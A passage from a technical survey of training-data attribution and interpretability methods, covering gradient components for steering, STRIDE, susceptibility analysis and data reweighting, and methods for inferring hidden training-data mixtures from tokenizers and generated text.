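Most of the 500 components had little in common with a recognisable task. Only 43 had a coherence score (the average similarity between the gradients of a component's top 20 documents) above 0.1, and five scored above 0.5. Rosser describes most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures. Coherence scores for random sets of 20 documents would show how far above chance 0.1 is.

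The coherent components mostly follow the type of task, such as classification or editing, rather than the subject. Bulleted and numbered lists have separate components. Of the 50 most coherent components, three represent grammar correction and five represent code generation, which may mean the dictionary has split each task into finer types. Two components represent what Rosser calls refusal, where the reply asks the user for missing input.

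### Steering with gradient components

In the steering test mentioned earlier, Rosser applied each of the five components to the model's weights at five strengths, in both directions. For each component, the model answered 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and 40 were neutral. A program then searched the answers for signs of the behaviour, such as at least two lines starting with a bullet.

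| Behaviour | Coherence | Without steering (%) | Highest (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The highest and lowest figures are the best results from ten settings on the same 100 questions, so selection exaggerates them, as it did the semi-NMF steering scores. With 100 independent answers and a true share near 50 per cent, the highest of ten settings with no effect could exceed that share by about 8 points on average, so the increases of 1 and 5 points are not evidence of an effect. The increases for yes/no answers and code are larger than 8 points but probably overstated. The 61-point increase for bulleted lists is far too large to be a result of selection.

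Rosser suggests that suppressing a behaviour is easier than amplifying it, and writes that all five components brought their behaviour close to zero, but code fell only from 42 to 28 per cent. The decreases are also harder to interpret than the increases, because a damaged model stops producing most kinds of structured answer. At high strengths, the yes/no component made the model incoherent. The model that never asked for missing input answered "Okay." instead. Randomly changing the weights by the same amount would show how much of the suppression is general damage. The rise in bulleted lists is the best evidence that a gradient component can represent a specific behaviour, because damage explains it poorly.

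Steering can show that a change to the weights produces bulleted lists, but it does not show that the component's top documents taught the model to write them. Rosser takes the gradients from the fine-tuned model, so they show how each document would change the finished weights. Only the influence-function approximation connects this to what would have happened without the document. One could test that connection by removing the top documents for bulleted lists, repeating the fine-tuning, and comparing the result with a model fine-tuned after removing the same number of random documents. Rosser did not do this, although it would take little compute with 5,000 documents and 2.2 million trainable parameters.

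### Attribution by varying the training data

Some attribution methods start from subsets of the training data instead of gradients. Let $M$ be a table with one row per subset and one column per training example, with a 1 where the subset contains the example. If $y$ lists how much each subset changes the loss on some input and $w$ lists the effects of the individual examples, the additive model is

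$$y\approx Mw .$$

The analyst knows $M$, so this is estimation from known sources rather than blind separation. There are usually far fewer subsets than examples, so the equations have many solutions, and an L1 penalty selects a sparse one. For example, if the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3} each have an effect of 3, the individual effects could be (0, 3, 0) or (3, 0, 3). The penalty is lower for the first, which attributes both subsets' effects to example 2.

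*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models, with up to 1,000 subsets for 11.4 million examples. Retraining a model for every subset would take too much compute, so STRIDE imitates the effect by training a small correction to the model's output for each one. The correction is computed from the model's activations and improves predictions on the subset while leaving other predictions mostly unchanged. A further term in the objective makes the corrections additive. Because STRIDE produces its scores without retraining any models, they are still estimates, like those of influence functions.

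To evaluate the methods, Dagli and colleagues retrained models on 256 random subsets of the data and checked how well each method's scores predicted these models' loss on 500 new texts. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering of the subsets.

| Method | Basis | 286 million parameters | 897 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Simulated subsets | 0.158 | 0.160 |
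| AirRep | Learned text similarity | 0.141 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA | Gradients | 0.113 | 0.114 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.084 | 0.086 |

STRIDE performed best, but its correlation of 0.16 means that its predictions account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in rank. Random differences between training runs probably explain part of the shortfall. Counting shared words, which doesn't use the model, achieved about half of STRIDE's correlation and three-quarters of the gradient method's. Gradient Atoms relies on the same kind of gradient similarity as LoGRA, so its groups may not predict the results of retraining well either.

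For small image and tabular models, Dagli and colleagues removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. This usually lowered the probability of the original answer much more than removing random examples did. For language models, they instead took one further training step on the highest-ranked examples and compared the benefit with that of random examples. The differences in log probability were all within 0.013 of zero. By their formula, a negative value means the chosen examples helped less than random ones, but they read negative values as success.

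A test with planted data is more informative because the right answer is known. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on web text with 100 copies of certain mathematics problems mixed in. The model then solved 82 to 90 per cent of those problems and about a tenth of the others. For each planted problem, they checked whether its copy had one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. LoGRA found 62 per cent of the copies, STRIDE found 33 per cent, and the two together found 74 per cent.

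AirRep did better than either, with 92 per cent, but it found copies slightly more often for problems the model had not memorised (94 per cent) than for problems it had (90 per cent), so it was matching text rather than measuring what training had done. Groups of documents with an obvious theme in NPEFF or Gradient Atoms could also come from matching text.

Training on random subsets can miss the effect of examples that teach the same thing, and components could help to reveal it. In the tests on language models, each subset kept about 30 per cent of the training examples. If 200 examples teach addition and any 50 are enough, a subset keeps 60 of them on average, and fewer than 50 only about one time in twenty. The model would nearly always learn to add, so the 200 examples would appear to have almost no effect. If gradient factorisation puts those examples in one component, an analyst can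 remove them all at once and retrain.

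## Factorising the response of model parts to changes in the data

A table can link the parts of a model to the training data, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each model part. Each entry measures how that part would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context. Factorising the table gives components, each of which pairs a pattern in the data with a group of model parts that respond to it together.

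Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of table in *Structural Inference* (2025). They call its entries susceptibilities, the physics term for how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

### Susceptibilities

Training produces one set of parameters, $w^*$, but many nearby settings perform almost as well. The definition uses this whole cloud of settings and gives each setting $w$ the probability

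$$p(w)\ \propto\ \exp\Bigl(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Bigr).$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the training data, $n\beta$ sets how strongly a higher loss counts against a setting, and $\gamma$ keeps the cloud close to $w^*$.

The model parts are usually attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work separately. For head $a$, let $\phi_a(w)=L(w)-L(w^*)$ be the rise in loss when only that head's parameters change. Now shift the data distribution from $q$ towards some other text $q'$, so that it becomes $(1-\epsilon)q+\epsilon q'$. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_a$ over the cloud changes:

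$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\langle\phi_a\rangle_\epsilon\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi_a,\ L'-L\bigr],$$

where $L'$ is the loss on the new text. The second form is useful because it needs no change to the data. Adding text makes the settings that predict it badly less probable. If the same settings also have a high $\phi_a$, its average falls. For a table with one row per token, $L'$ is the loss $\ell_i$ on a single token $i$ in its context.

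Suppose four equally likely settings of a head raise the overall loss by 0, 0, 2 and 2, and raise the loss on one token by 0, 0, 6 and 6. The token's loss rises by 0, 0, 4 and 4 more than the overall loss. The covariance between this difference and the overall loss is 4 − 1 × 2 = 2, so the susceptibility is −2. A token whose loss changes by 0, 0, −2 and −2 has a susceptibility of +2. After subtracting each head's average over tokens, Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as expression, meaning that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as suppression.

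If $\phi$ is instead the loss on another input, and the loss is bowl-shaped around $w^*$, the covariance is roughly proportional to $g_x^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}g_i$, which is the influence formula. The sampling approach doesn't invert the Hessian, which is an advantage in networks where the loss is flat in many directions.

### Sampling nearby parameters

Averaging over every parameter setting is infeasible, so Baker and colleagues sample settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Sampling starts at $w^*$. Each step moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. They sample separately for each head, keeping all other parameters fixed.

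Baker and colleagues took 100 draws from each of four chains for the token-level table. A correlation estimated from 400 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.05, but successive SGLD draws resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. They used the same draws for every token, so an unlucky set shifts the estimates for whole groups of tokens with similar losses, and the error can look like a pattern. They consider sampling quality their main limitation and say that the effect of the SGLD settings is poorly understood.

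### Finding a circuit that researchers already knew

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Earlier studies had worked out what many of its heads do, mostly by disabling them, so the right answer was partly known. The team sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text, scaled each head's column to mean zero and variance one, and ran PCA on each layer separately.

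| Component | Variance in first layer (%) | Variance in second layer (%) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34 | 99.14 | Word segmentation |
| 2 | 1.83 | 0.39 | Induction circuit |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.11 | Matching brackets |

The first component has nearly equal weights on all heads. It is positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated phrases, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues conclude that the strongest pattern in the table comes from the model having learned where words begin and end.

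Part of this component may come from the estimator. Their formula for head $a$ and token $i$ is

$$\hat\chi_{ia}=-\bigl\langle\phi_a\,(\ell_i-L)\bigr\rangle_{a}+\langle\phi_a\rangle_{a}\,\langle\ell_i-L\rangle_{\text{all}},$$

where the subscripts show whether the samples vary only the head or all the parameters. The last factor is the same for every head. It measures how much the prediction of token $i$ suffers when the whole network is disturbed, and it adds the same pattern to every column. It would also fit the signs, because context makes word endings and closing brackets easy to predict, so a disturbance has more to spoil. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities hardly correlate with a token's loss or with the effect of disabling a head, but neither check measures this factor. Taking both averages from the same samples would show how much of the 95 to 99 per cent remains.

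The second component is the more important result. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that repeats in a text, such as the two halves of a rare surname. When the first token reappears, the model can predict the second by copying it from the earlier occurrence, and the group of heads that does this is called the induction circuit. Heads in the first layer record which token came before each position, and induction heads in the second layer use that record to find the earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed.

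Earlier work had assigned five of this model's heads to the circuit, three in the first layer and two in the second. The second component has positive weights on exactly these five heads and negative weights on the other eleven. If every combination of signs were equally likely, an exact match in both layers would occur about once in 16,000 attempts. The circuit's heads also had the positive weights in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different seeds, which sampling noise would be unlikely to produce.

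An analyst who kept just enough components to explain 90 per cent of the variance would have kept only the first and missed the circuit. Delisle and Tan found the same danger in activations.

PCA's orthogonality also affects the interpretation. On the token side, the second component contrasts induction patterns with word endings, and Baker and colleagues infer that the other heads suppress the induction patterns that the circuit expresses. But the entries of any vector orthogonal to a uniform one sum to zero, so once the five circuit heads have positive weights, some other heads must have negative weights, whether or not they oppose the circuit. ICA or semi-NMF would not force these negative weights.

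The third component matches earlier findings less well. Five heads have clearly positive weights in it, but earlier work had linked only three of them to matching brackets.

### Modes of the data and clusters of tokens

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, explain why tokens should form groups in such a table. They start from the data alone, using a matrix with one row per context and one column per possible next token. Each entry is the probability $q(y\mid x)$ of token $y$ after context $x$. The SVD of this matrix gives what they call the modes of the data.

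For example, suppose either a capitalised word or a new line can follow a full stop, and their probabilities in three equally common contexts are (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The SVD gives one mode in the direction (1, 1), which describes the average continuation, and one in the direction (1, −1), which describes the choice between the two. The second mode has large coefficients of opposite sign in the first two contexts and a coefficient of zero in the third, ambiguous context.

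A token's row of susceptibilities is then a sum over pairs of modes, one from the context and one from the continuation:

$$\chi_i=\sum_g s_{ig}\,r_g-\bar\chi .$$

The coefficient $s_{ig}$ measures how much pair $g$ accounts for the token following its context, $r_g$ lists each head's response to that pair, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. This is the mixing model again, with coefficients that depend only on the data and components that depend on the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar coefficients, so their rows should be close. Rows may also be close because the model has not learned to respond to the difference between two tokens.

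The true probabilities $q(y\mid x)$ are unknown, so nobody can compute the modes of real text exactly. PCA can't recover all of them either, because it returns at most as many components as there are heads, and there are far more modes than that. Gordon and colleagues therefore looked for clusters of tokens. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and subtracted each row's mean, which removes the shared first component. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group.

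This gave 510 clusters. In the most informative cases, grouping by spelling would have given a different result:

- The asterisk has separate clusters for multiplication and for emphasis in formatted text.
- An opening bracket belongs to one cluster in a function call such as f(x) and to another in a list labelled (a), (b), (c).
- The letters *h*, *u*, *y*, *o* and *w* share a cluster when they are variable names after a multiplication sign.

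A language model wrote the labels and people reviewed them. For most clusters in a random sample of 30, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens.

Gordon and colleagues found a matching SAE component in Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family, for 259 of the 510 clusters. The two methods use different measurements, so the overlap is some evidence that the groups are not artefacts of either method. But both models were trained on the same text, and any method might group closing quotation marks. The match rate for clusters made from an untrained copy of Pythia-14M would be a useful baseline.

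The clusters also stayed together in susceptibilities computed from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, while random groups of tokens did not. New searches in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling is harder with more parameters, and because larger models respond to more modes at once, which blurs the groups. As with gradients, clustering puts each token in at most one group, and they propose dictionary learning as a possible remedy.

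### The learning coefficient

The choice of $\phi_a$ comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Let $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ be the volume of settings near $w^*$ whose loss is within $t$ of the minimum. Then

$$\lambda(w^*)=-\lim_{t\to0}\ \log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)} .$$

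With one parameter and the loss $w^2$, halving $t$ shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With the flatter loss $w^4$, the factor is $2^{1/4}$ and $\lambda=1/4$. A low coefficient therefore means the parameters can vary a lot without raising the loss much.

According to the theory, the negative log probability of the region around a solution is approximately $nL(w^*)+\lambda\log n$. If two solutions have the same loss, the region around the one with the lower coefficient is more probable by a factor of about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between their coefficients. With a million examples and a difference of 1/4, this factor is about 32.

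Researchers estimate the learning coefficient $\lambda$ as $n\beta\langle L(w)-L(w^*)\rangle$, which is the average of $\phi$ times a constant. A head's susceptibility is therefore a kind of rate of change of its learning coefficient as the data shift.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the inference backwards: they choose a change in the model and calculate which data should cause it. If $X$ is the table of susceptibilities, with tokens as rows, and $\delta$ lists small changes in the weight of each token in training, the averages $\mu$ of the heads' $\phi_a$ change by approximately

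$$d\mu = X^{\mathsf T}\delta ,$$

leaving out a constant. Using the SVD, $X=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, the smallest reweighting that achieves a target $d\mu$ is

$$\delta=\sum_{h}\frac{1}{\sigma_h}\,(v_h\cdot d\mu)\,u_h .$$

Each column $v_h$ of $V$ is a pattern over heads, and the matching column $u_h$ of $U$ is a pattern over tokens. To strengthen the head pattern $v_h$, the analyst reweights the tokens along $u_h$, scaled by $1/\sigma_h$, where $\sigma_h$ is the singular value. Weaker components therefore need larger reweightings. In the second layer of the 3-million-parameter model, the first singular value is about 16 times the second, so the same amount of change along the second component, induction, needs a reweighting about 16 times as large as along the first. Dividing by a small singular value also amplifies any error in the estimates.

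Wang and Murfet tested this on the induction circuit. They multiplied the training loss on the tokens most strongly tied to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models from scratch for each weight. They measured the circuit by where its heads attend, for example whether a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Almost no induction heads formed with a weight of 0, and they formed earlier with weights of 2 and 4 than with the normal weight of 1. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

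This is stronger evidence than a PCA plot, which describes associations in one finished model and is interpreted after the analyst has seen it. The component led to a prediction about models that had not yet been trained, and attention patterns, which are not used to compute susceptibilities, confirmed it. This test also included the retraining step that Rosser's gradient components lacked.

The experiment is weaker evidence that finding these tokens requires susceptibilities. Most of the tokens complete a repeated phrase, and a model is unlikely to learn to complete repeated phrases if training doesn't reward it for doing so. A simple rule that selects repeated pairs of tokens might work just as well, and would be the natural baseline.

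### Selecting between two algorithms

In the second experiment, the prediction is less obvious. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model can therefore reach perfect training accuracy by checking the nesting or by only counting brackets. A model that checks nesting rejects all the omitted strings, while one that only counts accepts them, so testing on these strings shows which rule the model learned.

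Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities at models of both kinds and looked for strings that would raise one solution's learning coefficient more than the other's. They identified two types. "Almost nested" strings are correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, so a nesting check detects the fault only there. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind and spend much of their length with more brackets closed than opened. A nesting check detects this fault early, while counting barely detects it.

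They added generated strings of each type to the training data and trained 100 models on each version. Accuracy on the omitted strings is close to 0 for counting and close to 1 for nesting.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction. The two rules agree on the label of every added string, so the new labels did not directly favour either rule. The fall to 0.004 is far too large to be due to chance. The rise to 0.497 is less certain, because the 100 models combine only ten seeds with ten orderings of the data and so are not independent trials.

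The mechanism matched the theory in only one of the two cases. The "almost nested" strings raised the learning coefficient of nesting models and left that of counting models nearly unchanged, as intended. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the coefficient of counting models, but they lowered it for all models. The drop was largest for nesting models, so the change still favoured nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order approximation.

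The argument also assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions that the probability cloud favours, which its proponents describe as a hypothesis with some support. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that susceptibility studies estimate responses by sampling and do not measure how far the response varies when training continues. In a small transformer learning modular addition, Truong briefly raised the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and repeated the continuation from each checkpoint three times. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93 per cent of the variance in response after 500 steps and 53 per cent after 2,000, with the rest coming from differences between repeats. The experiment changed the optimiser rather than the data, but it suggests that predictions over a long training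 run may be less reliable than short-term ones.

### Larger models and other columns

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model on the scores. Their reward model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, gave too much credit to long and heavily formatted answers. The columns of their table were losses on three parts of a benchmark, in which style favours the right answer, neither answer, or the wrong answer. They calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training comparisons and retrained the model with these weights.

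Accuracy where style favours the wrong answer rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, and accuracy where it favours the right answer fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent. Both changes were part of the target. For chat questions the two figures became almost equal, at about 66 per cent, so style no longer helped or hurt. For code they barely changed. As a severe side effect, accuracy on the easy comparisons for harmless requests that a model should answer fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced much of this fall to a small class of training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal.

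This shows that reweighting by susceptibility can change a model of practical size, but not that it reveals internal structure, because no column represented a part of the model. The target and the main test also came from the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues add that inverting an accurate estimate of the table may still give a poor estimate of the true inverse.

Tables with model parts as columns can be computed for moderately sized models. Baker and colleagues computed them for all 384 attention heads in each of the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models, at a cost of about $2,000 and $5,000 respectively. They do not expect PCA alone to find interesting structure in larger models, which respond to more complicated patterns.

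The choice of parts limits the result at any size. A table with one column per attention head cannot separate two functions that share a head, and it leaves out the MLP layers, which hold many of a transformer's parameters. Gillis and Rajkó's example with the missing neuron showed that leaving out a single column can make a component impossible to determine.

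## Recovering the proportions of sources in a training set

Reweighting a training set, as Wang and Murfet did, requires knowing what it contains, but many developers keep the data mixtures of their language models secret. An analyst who has the corpus can factorise its words, but otherwise has to work from things that depend on the corpus, such as the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or text that the model generates.

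### Topic models

A topic model factorises a table of word counts. Its components are topics, and its coefficients are each topic's share of each document. The shares in a document add up to one.

Suppose that a court topic uses "verdict" 20 times and "appeal" 30 times per 1,000 words, while a football topic uses "goalkeeper" 10 times and "appeal" 10 times. One document is 70 per cent court and 30 per cent football, and another is 20 per cent court and 80 per cent football. With columns for "verdict", "goalkeeper" and "appeal", the table is

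$$\begin{pmatrix}14&3&24\\4&8&14\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}20&0&30\\0&10&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The analyst has only the left-hand side. "Verdict" and "goalkeeper" are anchor words, the text version of separability. Each occurs in only one topic, so its column is proportional to that topic's shares. The "appeal" column is 1.5 times the "verdict" column plus the "goalkeeper" column, so an algorithm can rule it out as an anchor. To get the shares, the analyst divides the "verdict" column by 20 and the "goalkeeper" column by 10, the only divisors that make the shares add up to one in both documents. If the documents are equally long, the corpus is 45 per cent court and 55 per cent football.

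Real documents are too short for this to work directly. A word with a frequency of 4 per 1,000 occurs about once in a 250-word article, and often not at all. Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra proved in 2012 that an algorithm can still recover the topics efficiently if every topic has an anchor word, and in 2013 Arora and a larger group published a faster version. Both algorithms use a table of how often each pair of words occurs in the same document. The table covers the whole corpus, so the noise from individual documents averages out.

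Each row of that table, once scaled to add up to one, gives the proportions of the words that accompany a given word. The row for an anchor word reflects one topic. The row for any other word is an average of the anchors' rows, weighted by the share of its occurrences that comes from each topic. In the example, about 71 per cent of the occurrences of "appeal" come from the court topic, so its row is 0.71 times the row for "verdict" plus 0.29 times the row for "goalkeeper".

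### Topics and sources

The topics in a corpus may not match the sources that its developer combined. An encyclopaedia article and a forum post can both be about football, and word counts omit much of what distinguishes them. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, two collections of web pages filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive. A classifier given the full text was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered accuracy to 72 per cent, and a classifier that used only word frequencies was right 63 per cent of the time.

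Dividing a training set by topic can still be more useful than dividing it by source. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that clustered documents by their embeddings, had a language model name the clusters, and chose training proportions for these topics instead of for sources. The resulting models performed better than those trained on source proportions with the same mixing method and training budget.

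HypotheSAEs (Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and co-authors, 2025) factorises embeddings of whole texts instead of word counts. It trains an SAE on the embeddings, selects the components that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and asks a language model to describe them. If the outcome is which of two datasets a text came from, the descriptions are hypotheses about how the datasets differ.

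Topic models and SAEs are blind methods. *Domain2Vec* (2025) instead describes a dataset in terms of reference domains fixed in advance. A classifier $f$ gives each document a probability for every domain, and the dataset's vector is the average over $N$ sampled documents:

$$v=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\text{document}_j).$$

These vectors can guide the choice of a training mixture. If two datasets have the vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the text on which the model should do well has (0.5, 0.5), an equal mixture of the two datasets matches that text. This approach assumes that a model does better on text that resembles its training data. The classifier's errors also affect the average, so two datasets with the same vector may still differ.

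### How a tokenizer is built

Blind factorisation is much harder if the corpus is hidden, because it needs many rows that mix the sources in different amounts, and a tokenizer reflects only one overall mixture. The methods for hidden corpora described below all estimate weights for known sources. The analyst lists the possible sources and supplies samples of each.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the tokenizer. Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary in four steps:

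1. Split the training text into words, and each word into bytes (for English, single letters and symbols).
2. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens within words.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add this merge to a list.
4. Recount the pairs and repeat until the vocabulary is large enough.

A program splits new text by applying the merges in the same order, so it needs the whole ordered list. Developers often publish this list even when the model is closed, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate costs.

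The order of the merges reflects the training data. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break. This was the most frequent pair in the training text after the first 51 merges, which suggests that the text contained a lot of code.

### From merges to proportions

Suppose that a tokenizer's training data contained only English and French. Per unit of text, "th" occurs 10 times in English and once in French, while "qu" occurs twice in English and 9 times in French. If $\alpha$ is the share of English and the first merge is "qu", then "qu" was at least as frequent as "th":

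$$2\alpha+9(1-\alpha)\ \ge\ 10\alpha+1(1-\alpha).$$

This simplifies to $8\ge16\alpha$, so at most half of the text was English.

The second merge can give a lower limit. Suppose it is "th", and that "es" occurs 3 times per unit of English and 6 times per unit of French. Then $10\alpha+(1-\alpha)\ge3\alpha+6(1-\alpha)$, so at least 42 per cent of the text was English. Two merges have narrowed the English share to between 42 and 50 per cent, and thousands more can narrow it much further.

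In general, let $\alpha_i$ be the share of source $i$, and $m_t$ the pair merged at step $t$. The analyst applies the first $t-1$ merges to a sample of each source and counts how often each pair $p$ then occurs per unit of text, which gives $n^{(t)}_{i,p}$. Every step yields one inequality for each pair that was not chosen:

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,n^{(t)}_{i,m_t}\ \ge\ \sum_i\alpha_i\,n^{(t)}_{i,p}.$$

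The counts come from samples, not from the tokenizer's actual training data, so they contain errors. One inequality might require at least 50 per cent English and another at most 49, and no mixture would satisfy both. Hayase and colleagues therefore add two non-negative allowances to the left-hand side, $u_t$ for the merge and $v_p$ for the competing pair, and look for the shares that need the smallest total allowance:

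$$\min\ \sum_t u_t+\sum_p v_p,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1 .$$

This is a linear program (the quantity to minimise and the constraints are all linear), so standard software can solve it. The full program can have tens of billions of inequalities, but most of them don't affect the answer. The solver starts with equal shares for all sources, finds the inequalities that these shares violate, and solves a smaller program with only those. It then adds any inequalities that the new answer violates and solves again, repeating until the answer violates none. Easy cases take a few minutes, and commercial tokenizers take up to a day.

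### Accuracy on known mixtures

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they trained themselves, with 100 random mixtures for each setting and 10 gigabytes of text per tokenizer. They compared it with two simpler methods. One measures how compactly the tokenizer encodes text from each source, since a tokenizer should encode familiar text in fewer tokens. The other assigns each token in the vocabulary to the source where it is most frequent and counts the tokens per source.

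The table gives the typical error in a source's share, in percentage points, for mixtures of five sources. (These are square roots of the typical mean squared errors.)

| Method | Natural languages | Programming languages | Kinds of English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Encoding efficiency | 9.8 | 5.4 | 14 |
| Token classification | 8.7 | 11 | 15 |
| Linear program | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

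The kinds of English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and scientific papers) are harder to separate than languages because most of them share a vocabulary and differ only slightly in how often they use each word. The linear program was also accurate with many more sources. Its typical error was 0.01 points for all 112 languages together.

In these tests, the samples used for counting came from the same collections as the tokenizers' training text, a closer match than an outsider usually has. When the tokenizers were trained on web text and the samples came from Wikipedia in the same ten languages, the typical error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 points. The estimate is still useful for a language that makes up a tenth of the data, but not for one that makes up 1 per cent.

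### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues then estimated the shares of 116 sources in the training data of ten published tokenizers, the newest from 2024. Four of their estimates are below. The Claude tokenizer is the one used by the first two generations of the model, and the figure for code in Gemma is the share left after subtracting English and other languages.

| Tokenizer | Code (%) | Languages other than English (%) | English books (%) |
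|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 15.2 | 2.7 | 26.3 |
| Gemma | 25.9 | 28.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5 | 3.7 | 17.4 |

For GPT-4o, they estimate that 39 per cent of the text was in languages other than English, which fits OpenAI's description of the model as more multilingual than its predecessors. They also estimate that GPT-2's tokenizer data were 99.1 per cent English, and OpenAI had filtered those data to keep only English. These comparisons support the rough split between English and other languages, but they can't confirm the exact percentages.

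The estimates for books are less certain. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, yet the method attributes 15.4 per cent of its training data to books. Hayase and colleagues note that OpenAI had found some books in the data and suggest that there may have been more. Alternatively, pages recommended on Reddit may read more like books than the average web page. The samples of web text came from Common Crawl, so the linear program could fit such pages best as a mixture of ordinary web pages and books. Adding an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data to the list of sources would test this explanation.

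The tokenizers of LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral start from characters instead of bytes, which makes the estimates less accurate. In a test on ten languages, the typical error was 0.9 percentage points for character-based tokenizers and 0.015 for byte-based ones. Hayase and colleagues think this is because some writing systems have far more characters than others. Each pair of characters in those systems is rarer, so their merges come late in the list, and the analysis covers only the early part.

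### Estimates from generated text

A language model learns to imitate its training data, so the text it generates should contain the sources in roughly the same proportions as that data. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one trained on a known mixture of four sources and the other on a known mixture of seven. They started each model from a single random token, generated 2,048 texts and used a classifier to assign each text to a source. The estimated proportions were close to the true ones for most sources. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) also uses freely generated text as a proxy for the composition of training data.

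A source's proportion depends on whether it is measured in texts or bytes. If half of the generated texts are code files and half are web pages, but the code files are three times as long, code makes up three-quarters of the bytes.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, add a correction for the classifier's mistakes. They first run the classifier on text from known sources. Row $i$ of a matrix $A$ holds its average output for source $i$. If $\bar p$ is its average output for the generated texts and $\pi$ lists the unknown proportions, then

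$$\bar p\approx\pi A,\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\|\pi A-\bar p\|^2,\quad \pi_i\ge0,\ \sum_i\pi_i=1 .$$

This is the mixing model with a single row of data and known components. Suppose the classifier's average output is (0.9, 0.1) for web pages and (0.3, 0.7) for encyclopaedia articles. If its average for the generated texts is (0.66, 0.34), the corrected share of web pages is 60 per cent, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. Without the correction, the estimate would be 66 per cent.

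Luo and colleagues tested eight models with published mixtures. For each model, they took the smaller of the true and estimated shares of each source and added these up, so a perfect estimate scores 100 per cent.

| Models | Number of sources | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-65B | 6 | 94 to 95 |
| Amber-13B | 6 | 79 |
| GPT-Neo and two Pythia models | 17 | 62 to 66 |
| StarCoder | 87 | 30 |

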